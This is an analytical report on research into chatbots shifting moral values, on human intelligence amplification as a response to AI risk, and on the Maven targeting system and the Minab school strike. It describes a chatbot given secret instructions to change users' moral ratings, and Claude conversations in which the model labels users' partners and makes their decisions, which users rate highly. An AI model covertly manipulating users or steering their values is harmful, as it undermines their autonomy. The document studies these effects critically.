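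People moved towards the ethics of the chatbot they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in concern for rules and 0.98 in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight and conclude that people had internalised the principles. But the gap in concern for rules had shrunk by about two-fifths, and because the dilemmas were the same each time, some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

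Memory matters less in the second experiment, in which 274 people judged the dilemmas, with or without a chatbot, and then rated eleven policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's concern for rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the eleven, including legal abortion and compulsory vaccination. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. These indirect effects are estimated from how people's concern for rules related to their views on policy, so they are weaker evidence than a difference in support between the groups would be.

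Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot, and people who had started with similar values diverged. At least some of them would have reached a different view with the other chatbot, so the change alone doesn't show that they reflected and improved their views, as the nurse might.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 53 people rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 to 9. The chatbot they then talked to had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 26 people who gave ratings both above and below 5, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later they were 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings of acts discussed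 with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

A weakness of this design is that the chatbot pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, where they tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the ratings did not change significantly in that time. They cite the fact that participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing as evidence that people had not noticed the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader.

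Machines may be no more persuasive than people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI that explained its answers swayed 165 people's moral choices about as much as a human majority did. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30% of participants reversed their judgement of a dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments, but the experiment did not test the same arguments from a person.

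There is less evidence about the newest models. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used replies written by GPT-5.5, but measured which adviser people preferred, not whether their values changed. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then saw three advisers respond to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, appealed to the participant's values but recommended the option that went against them. For someone devoted to family, it might recommend the promotion because the money would help the children.

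This suggests that many people want an adviser to challenge their conclusions while respecting their aims. However, Park and colleagues inferred from the questionnaire which option each person's values favoured, instead of using the person's own choice. Some participants may have picked the "opposed" adviser because they agreed with its recommendation. Participants were also more willing to consult an adviser than to delegate to one. For new tasks, 12% rejected all three advisers when they only had to consult one, compared with 38% when the adviser would act for them.

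### Moral advice in 1.5 million conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the dilemmas and often instruct the chatbot to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at what people ask in ordinary use. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Other AI models read and rated the conversations so that the researchers did not have to see private messages.

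Anthropic defines a value judgement as distorted if it is not true to the person's own values, and an action as distorted if it conflicts with those values. It gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. Their value judgement is distorted if a conversation with Claude leads them to value job titles and pay above the creative work they really care about. Their action is distorted if they send a cover letter drafted by Claude that leaves out what motivates them.

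Because a conversation rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they measured how far users handed moral questions over to Claude, from occasionally asking for its opinion to systematically relying on its moral judgement. For actions, they measured how far users handed over decisions that depend on their values.

| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
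|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at these rates a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 48,000 daily for value judgements and 17,000 for actions. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest share of any topic, had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including false beliefs, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

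Users usually asked for this help, wanting to know whether they were in the wrong or what to text a partner, and they rarely argued with the reply. Claude called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and wrote complete messages for users to send. It made the decision for them, which most of these users wanted rather than resisted.

The ratings scale favours the Socratic assistant over Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser. A conversation scores "none" for value distortion if the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives, which is close to what the Socratic assistant would do. A user who regularly asked Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser what was right could score "moderate", even if the adviser always applied the user's principles correctly. The rates therefore measure how much people delegate, and some of that delegation may serve their values well.

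The ratings are also approximate. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise such ratings could therefore encourage people to hand over their decisions. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user's value judgement or action had actually been distorted, but those signs often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

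### What a transcript leaves out

In the main sample, 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,500, showed signs of distorted actions. Some users had sent a message Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgement had demonstrably been distorted.

Some users' values may still have changed. A transcript shows what a user asked, what the chatbot answered and whether the user objected, but seldom what the user valued beforehand, what they did next or what they would have done without the advice. The analysis also treated each conversation separately, so it would not have detected a gradual change over months.

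Regret is not a reliable sign that a machine's advice conflicted with the values a person held before taking it. A woman who follows Claude's advice to confront her sister may regret it because the conversation went badly, even though honesty had always mattered to her. Another may come to value self-protection over family because Claude kept recommending it, and feel no regret because she now judges the result by her new values. Looking for regret will therefore miss the people whose values have changed most completely.

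A better study would record people's priorities, give a random half of them advice about real decisions, and ask both groups about their priorities again after some months away from the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues did something similar with imaginary dilemmas. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which, according to its title, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve. Well-being is not the same as staying true to one's values, but the trial shows that researchers can study real advice over time.

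### Acting on advice one cannot defend

If the nurse reports her colleague because the software recommended it, she may have done the right thing, but the only reason she can give her colleague is the software's recommendation. She had control because she could have ignored the advice, but she doesn't know why reporting was right. Lara and Deckers argue that morality depends on people reaching their positions by reasoning, so blindly accepting a machine's advice undermines it. On this view, the nurse did not exercise moral judgement about the error when she chose an adviser.

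However, people have always relied on priests, parents and wise friends. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that most of us sometimes ask what a person we admire would do, and they regard their software as a better-informed adviser of the same kind. Choosing whom to trust is itself a judgement that a person can defend. The nurse might say that her friend has worked on wards for thirty years and has never advised her badly.

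A machine's moral advice is harder to trust on the basis of its accuracy, because nobody can publish an error rate for it without first agreeing on the right answers. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser partly avoids this problem, because a nurse using it can check whether a recommendation follows from the weights she gave her values. A friend, unlike a machine, has to face her if the advice turns out badly. People also turn to different friends, whereas millions may consult the same model and make the same mistake. But friends have interests of their own, and a chatbot will explain its reasoning as often as she asks.

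How much a person needs to understand a machine's moral advice before acting on it should depend on who bears the consequences. If she asks which charity to support, trusting the machine may be enough. If her decision could end a colleague's career, she owes him reasons he can dispute, and "the software recommended it" is not such a reason. She could have asked for reasons before acting, so she remains responsible for the decision if she didn't.

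Her responsibility is smaller if someone has hidden the adviser's aims from her. The participants in Teng and colleagues' study did not know that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds. If one of them had later excused a corrupt manager at work, whoever wrote those instructions would deserve a good part of the blame.

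## Proposals to make people more intelligent so that they can handle AI

Some writers on AI risk want to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that anyone alive is clever enough to make advanced AI safe. They call this human intelligence amplification. A leading advocate is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade researching how to align AI with human aims. He later co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which Undark (2026) describes as a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering for humans.

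### Fifty extra IQ points

In his 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, present-day brain implants and language models as too weak, and favours choosing or editing the genes of future children. A polygenic score adds up many small genetic differences associated with a trait. Existing scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations would then raise its expected IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

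This calculation assumes that the genetic differences cause the differences in IQ, and that their effects keep adding up far beyond the scores of anyone who has ever lived. Researchers also don't fully understand how to give an engineered cell the chemical markings it needs to grow into a healthy baby. Even if the method worked, a gain of 50 points would be less than half of what the survey's goal requires, which is many people seven standard deviations above average.

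The methods parents can buy today are much weaker. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Eugenics Lurk in the Shadow of CRISPR* quotes Ghirardi and colleagues, who wrote in September 2026 that American parents can already pay to screen IVF embryos for behavioural traits. Benson-Tilsen calculates that choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would add only about four IQ points, partly because siblings' scores differ less than strangers' do.

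### Why more intelligence might help

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that amplifying human intelligence would reduce the risk of human extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of thinking. He assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody first works out how to align it, an assumption many AI researchers dispute.

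He begins with the reversal test, a check for status quo bias. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AGI. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. He admits that this isn't a proof. One weakness is that societies have adapted to people as they are, so a large change in either direction could make things worse.

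His more substantial argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, he thinks an AI that causes havoc is much easier to build than one that helps people, and that a fatal first attempt would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Extra intelligence should therefore help people trying to do good more than people doing harm.

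He adds that millions of geniuses curing diseases would leave less reason to gamble on AGI, and that more intelligent AI developers would be more likely to see the danger. Some people say that humanity needs wisdom and better values instead. He replies that these are also difficult cognitive tasks, and that "even values depend on understanding".

### His own list of possible harms

Benson-Tilsen set out the opposing case himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026). He doesn't believe many of its points as stated, but says some give him "real pause".

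The most direct worry is that more intelligent people would build dangerous AI sooner. Speculative research on AGI depends heavily on difficult ideas, so cognitive amplification would help it a lot, and it is hard to regulate because it needs little equipment. Amplification would help regulation less, because explaining the danger and negotiating rules takes time however clever the negotiators are.

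Speeding up safety research only as much as AI development would not be enough. Suppose that dangerous AI is 20 years away and a way to make it safe is 40 years away. If amplification doubles the speed of both, the danger arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20. For the solution to arrive first, amplification would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as AI development. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to doubt that it would. AI developers can run experiments and divide the work among many fairly clever people, whereas he thinks safety research depends more on a few exceptional people.

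Other worries concern values. People willing to use a controversial technology on themselves or their children may be unusually reckless. Very intelligent people may become overconfident, and society may be worse at passing its norms on to them. He compares enhancement that raises IQ but not wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

Changing a mind may also change what it values. The 2024 survey rates this risk highest for brain emulation, running a copy of a brain on a computer. The deeper structures that shape values would be especially hard to copy, and scientists would have to fill the gaps by trial and error. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people can guide such changes because they can observe their own minds, and that this ability grows with intelligence. But participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment underestimated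 how much ChatGPT influenced their moral judgements.

Genetic selection makes drift harder even to define, because a child has no earlier values for comparison, whereas a patient with a brain stimulator can consider a new wish while the device is off. As an adult, the child would be as responsible for their decisions as anyone else, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible for solving a problem that their parents chose for them before birth. Benson-Tilsen worries that some parents would enlist their children in a cause.

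Other people object to the technology itself. In the discussion of *New cause area* (2026), which Benson-Tilsen posted under the name TsviBT, one critic called it a form of eugenics and another predicted that enhanced groups would treat others as inferior. He replied that parents should choose for themselves and that the technology should be cheap and open to everyone. Open access would reduce inequality, but it would also rule out restricting enhancement to people with good motives.

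### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could endanger humanity. Their argument has four main steps.

1. Cognitive enhancement speeds up science, which gives more people the power to do enormous harm.
2. A few ill-disposed people with that power are enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. Greater intelligence does not by itself give people better motives.
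4. Cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement therefore adds to the danger.

In *The duty to be morally enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) use "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice, with drugs or genetic changes as well as education. They describe these two traits as the central moral drives.

The second step makes the number of people with dangerous power as important as their average character. Suppose that one person in ten million would destroy the world if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one would destroy the world is about 0.01%. With a million people, the chance is about 10%, and with ten million, it is about 63%.

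In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), Persson and Savulescu point out that they had called scientific progress worse only "in one respect", and they deny wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. But they speculate that technological development has been bad overall since people gained the means to end all life on Earth, and will remain so until people can be trusted with those means.

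### What Harris and Fenton attack

The philosopher John Harris attacks the first step by denying that it is easier to do great harm than great good. A smallpox vaccine can save as many people as the disease would have killed, and someone who stops a madman from destroying the world saves everyone in it.

Persson and Savulescu reply that most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but few get the chance to save as many. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide programme, whereas spreading the virus through airports would be much quicker. Stopping someone who tries to destroy the world protects it only until the next threat, but if he succeeds, the loss is permanent. Their argument is the stronger one, but it doesn't settle whether enhancement would help attackers or defenders more.

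Benson-Tilsen accepts the same asymmetry but draws the opposite conclusion. He reasons that if harm is easy, people can already do it, so extra intelligence mainly helps with the harder work of doing good. This is plausible for crimes that need little skill, but less so for designing a new virus, if only a few experts can do that now and enhancement would add thousands more. Which of them is right therefore depends on how much intelligence a particular catastrophe requires, which may differ between viruses and AI.

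Harris's more important reply, to the third step, is that reasoning is a main source of moral improvement, so cognitive enhancement would achieve much of what Persson and Savulescu want from moral enhancement. This is true of wrongs that come from ignorance. A factory owner who doesn't know that her waste is poisoning a river may stop once she understands the chemistry. But if she knows and doesn't care, understanding the chemistry better may only help her hide the pollution. Harris himself says we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should.

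Even if Harris is right about most people, the second step limits how much this helps. If enhancement halved the share of ill-disposed people but gave ten times as many people the power to cause a catastrophe, there would still be five times as many dangerous people. Moral enhancement would also have a limited effect, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu endorsed making it compulsory, which would require governments to decide which motives citizens should have.

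Elizabeth Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) mainly disputes what follows from the fourth step. Fenton argues that forgoing enhancement is also dangerous, because survival may depend on the science that enhanced people would produce. For example, more able scientists and economists might solve climate change in time. Biological moral enhancement would itself need major scientific advances. Gordon and Ragonese make a similar point in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extending Harris's worry about delaying life-saving research to research on moral enhancement.

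Fenton also rejects Persson and Savulescu's comparison with a lottery. They say it would be almost crazy to accept a 1% chance of losing everything for a 2% chance of a small gain. She replies that science offers large gains to people who live with disease, disability or failed harvests.

Fenton's reply succeeds as an argument against waiting for moral enhancement, but it doesn't show that the danger in the fourth step isn't real. Persson and Savulescu can accept most of her reply, and in 2013 they asked why people could not pursue both kinds of enhancement. Fenton also overstates her example in saying that people will "almost certainly" not solve climate change without enhancement. Since 2010, unenhanced engineers have made solar power and batteries far cheaper.

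### How far values depend on understanding

The two sides make different assumptions about how far people's values depend on what they understand, and part of this disagreement is empirical. Harris and Benson-Tilsen hope that more intelligent people will also have better aims, which should happen if values mostly follow from understanding. But if values mostly come from altruism and a sense of justice, people could become much more intelligent without caring more about anyone else.

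The best evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate comes from repeated games. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play a game in which each player gains by cheating now but may lose a partner's cooperation later. The higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more. An earlier version of the paper reports no such difference when the game was likely to end sooner, so the higher scorers were probably better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them, rather than kinder.

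Intelligence is also weakly associated with foresight. Shamosh and Gray's 2008 meta-analysis, *Delay discounting and intelligence*, found a correlation of about 0.23 between intelligence and willingness to wait for a larger reward. That would account for about 5% of the variation in patience.

The evidence on biased reasoning is less encouraging, because more intelligent people seem neither better nor worse at judging evidence fairly when it bears on their own opinions. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak concluded that the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions has very little to do with intelligence. Some earlier work suggested that people who were good with numbers were even more partisan when interpreting political data, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association either way in a large, representative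 American sample.

Together, these results support Persson and Savulescu's third step more than Harris's reply, but only for differences that already exist between people. None of the studies raised anyone's intelligence, and averages reveal little about the rare people who might want to cause a catastrophe. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk. This is weak evidence, because hardly anyone of any ability does, but it counts against the idea that intelligence alone makes people see the danger and act on it. The reply was that such work also takes other, less understood traits, and that intelligence helps a great deal when people have them.

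The philosophical question is whether there are moral truths that a better reasoner would find. If there are, more intelligent people might come to agree about ethics as mathematicians agree about proofs. If there aren't, better reasoning could still make each person's values more consistent, but it might only make an egoist more consistently selfish. Experiments can't settle this, since people may agree because they went to the same schools rather than because they found a moral truth.

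Whether moral truths exist may matter less for safety than it first appears. People could know such truths and still not act on them, and even if there are none, intelligent people could avoid a catastrophe because they don't want to die in it. Either way, somebody would have to find out whether enhanced people behave better, which would take decades.

### Too slow for AI

The most common practical objection is that AI is developing faster than children grow up. One estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that $200 million to $1 billion could produce the genetic technology in five to ten years. The children would need another 15 to 20 years before they could contribute, so the first would start work 20 to 30 years from now. Current funding is far smaller. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), also by Benson-Tilsen, describes a round of $2–4 million from the Survival and Flourishing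 Fund for human enhancement of all kinds.

Benson-Tilsen says in *New cause area* that nobody should be more than 80% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He also thinks that having enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50 would cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. Having them ten years earlier matters only if AGI would otherwise arrive in that decade. If the chance of that were 5%, and enhanced people could prevent a disaster one time in five, the risk would fall by one percentage point. If the chance were 1%, it would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. His estimate therefore depends heavily on AGI being slow to arrive.

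If it isn't slow, he wants governments to pause AI development first, and calls this the top priority. But he argues that a pause needs a way to end safely. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes a guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that unenhanced researchers would fail even with a hundred years. A pause lasting until the first enhanced children grew up would have to hold for decades, and people of ordinary intelligence would have to agree to it and enforce it.

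## Military planners using Maven and the strike on the Minab school

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, software that its maker, the data company Palantir, says lets one planner do the work of dozens. American forces used it to prepare for the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, two missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say the missiles were American, though the US has not publicly accepted responsibility. These people disagree with others about how much the software contributed to the strike.

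### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the reporter Katrina Manson says that every US combatant command now uses the resulting system. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main products. Computer-vision algorithms trained on drone footage pick out objects such as vehicles, and the Maven Smart System shows information from drones, radar, satellites and written reports in one display. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares the system to Google Earth with white dots, each with coordinates and a label marking the place as friend or foe.

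Planners can prepare a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging. The system suggests targets, helps to rank them, and works out which munitions and how much fuel a strike would need. Press reports say it also contains Claude, Anthropic's language model, but differ on what Claude does there. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says Claude scans and summarises documents, while Military Times says it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Planners still have to draw their own conclusions from a summary, whereas a ranking or draft justification already contains one.

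Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says he wants to make service members "superhuman". By his account, planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks before the war on Iran. On those figures, planning time fell from at least one working week per target to about five minutes, even if the planner worked twelve hours a day for the whole fortnight. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and other people review the targets afterwards. But nobody can investigate a building in five minutes, so a planner working at that pace has to trust the record that describes it.

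### How the school became a target

The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. It appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), and The New Indian Express retells it with some further details. The officials, who are anonymous and said they could not share everything they knew, describe the following sequence.

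1. Military databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. The school stood on land that had been part of a Guard compound.
2. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
3. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification stayed in place.
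4. In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault. Negotiations with Iran had just collapsed, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.
5. Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of the work now took minutes.
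6. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target. Confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout.
7. Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team looked at it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and officials had also decided not to involve it in planning.
8. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, among more than 1,000 targets that US forces and their allies struck in the first 24 hours.

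Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Local authorities reported at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported 168 dead. There has been no final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images of that age would date from around 2019, after the playground had appeared in commercial pictures. So either the military's images were somewhat older, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it. Newer images would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

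### What the inquiries have found

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the strike, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By July, members of Congress were demanding the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not published the report in late November.

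A United Nations fact-finding mission was the first to report. On 17 September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the US had gone beyond negligence and acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

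The finding of recklessness is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, because a reviewer who is confident that a building belongs to the Guard isn't aware of a substantial risk that it is a school. Both could still be right if they concern different people. Senior officials might have known that rushing 1,000 targets past a depleted civilian-harm team would probably cause some mistakes, even if nobody doubted this particular target.

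The mission also found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is right, somebody had a recent reason for choosing the building, and the old classification does not fully explain the strike.

### An old human mistake

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame people rather than AI. They say the compound was probably on a target list the US had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not known, fixed ones. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images or failed to add the school to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

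They are right about where the error began, since the classification was out of date years before anyone entered it into Maven for this war. But a site can stay on a target list for decades without being attacked. Somebody had to move this one into the plan for the first day, and Bloomberg's sources say it came out of Maven as a recommendation. Albergotti's article appeared in March, six months before the Bloomberg account.

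Whether AI would have caught the mistake depends on what people asked it to do. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in poor conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure image recognition. Current language models are good at a different task, searching the web for a school at a given address, but there is no public evidence that anyone used one this way for Minab.

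If planners would have chosen the site for the first day even without Maven, then Maven only sped up their decision. The fault would then lie almost entirely in the database and with the people who maintained it. Testing this would require a baseline of the same planners' choices without Maven.

### Too many targets and too little time

Officials cited by Bloomberg say that the order for a huge first assault created an urgency that contributed to the error. In the drift-diffusion model, people who must hurry lower their threshold for deciding, so they decide on less evidence.

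More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to find new evidence, such as a recent image or the school's website. Longer deliberation helps when the evidence tends to favour the right answer, but here the database entry and the old images pointed to the wrong one. Another hour studying them might only have made a reviewer more certain of it.

The error also went uncorrected for years when nobody was in a hurry. That counts against blaming the rush in February, though not decisively, because a planned strike often prompts people to check a record properly. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally have looked at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed wrong, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one at Minab, but a reviewer with hundreds of other targets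 waiting would have had less chance to notice a problem.

A longer target list can also cause more deaths without making any single decision worse. Suppose that one target record in 200 wrongly labels a civilian building as military, and that reviewers catch 80% of these mistakes. A list of 200 targets would lead to 0.2 wrong strikes on average, and a list of 1,000 would lead to one. If haste also reduced the share that reviewers catch to 60%, the longer list would lead to two. Giving reviewers enough time to catch 80% again would reduce that to one, but the remaining increase from 0.2 comes from the length of the list.

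### Relying on a check that did not exist

A third explanation is that people checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but that users of such tools often expect something different from what the contract says.

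This would be the kind of automation bias that leads to errors of omission. For example, a reviewer working alone might catch 40 of every 100 stale records. If she relaxes because she believes software has already screened them, she might catch only 20, and 80 would get through instead of 60. If the software really had removed half of the stale records first, only 40 would get through, even with the relaxed reviewer. Her trust would be justified only if the software worked, and she might not be able to tell from her screen whether it did.

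The number of human checks may have given false reassurance in the same way. Suppose five reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing that a record is wrong. If they investigate separately, all five miss the error about 8% of the time. If they all read the same database entry and notice the same things, they miss it 60% of the time. Each approval would then look like fresh confirmation to the next reviewer, although it relied on the same entry. Amin and colleagues described the same double-counting in cases where a doctor and a machine read the same X-ray.

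Bloomberg reports steady confidence, which fits this explanation better than haste, since rushed people who knew they were cutting corners should have been less sure. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The officials spoke of "some personnel" and did not say whether those people had reviewed the Minab site. No one has published a comparison of how carefully the same staff check targets with and without Maven.

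### The same war without the software

Militaries hit the wrong buildings because of outdated records long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its previous address. If the planners of the 2026 Minab strike had been given the same order and database but no Maven, they could easily have made the same mistake, though perhaps more people would have tired themselves copying entries by hand.

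However, without Maven they might not have received the same order. By Sankar's figures, the older method would have taken dozens of people months to prepare 1,000 targets. The government would have had to start earlier, assign far more staff or strike fewer targets on the first day. A shorter list might still have included the site, because the Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command. But planners would probably have dropped outlying buildings before headquarters.

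Maven therefore probably did not create the mistake, but probably made it easier to act on. The Pentagon could test this by counting how many of the 1,000 records were out of date, checking which targets had appeared in earlier war plans, and asking a separate team to plan a sample of the strikes without the software's recommendations. If that team also put the school on its first-day list, Albergotti's sources would have a much stronger case.

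### Speed as a military aim

Speed can be valuable in war. Officials told Bloomberg that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and destroying a missile launcher before it fires may save lives on the other side. That reasoning is strongest for launchers, aircraft and ships, which can move. A building will usually still be there next week, so planners could have delayed strikes on doubtful fixed targets and still hurried the rest. The main exception is a building believed to hold a commander who might leave, which is why the UN mission's finding about intelligence on a commander matters.

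Fast strikes also don't necessarily win wars. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible but don't address whether hitting them leads to victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

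*How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, the Iranian news agency ABNA's summary of the article, adds that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told the Pentagon in July that the list of targets in Iran was largely exhausted. Planners had thus nearly finished the task the software helps with, but the war was not over.

This resembles Koon's worry that a tool which excels at one narrow measure will crowd out other considerations. Targets hit per day are easy to count, and a higher count can pass for progress. The aim of hitting targets faster did not come from Maven. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and commanders have long wanted to act faster than their enemies. But the software made that aim much easier to achieve, which is a reason to examine it more carefully. Instead, the Pentagon moved to extend Maven's use in March, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg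 signed a memo that made it an official programme and pushed all the services to adopt it by September.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether such tools generally make targeting better or worse. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) used records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, to look for a pattern in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of Maven's introduction; the last row is calculated from them.

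| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in the number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Chance could easily explain the change in how often a strike harmed civilians, because only about nine of the earlier 64 strikes, or one in seven, did so.

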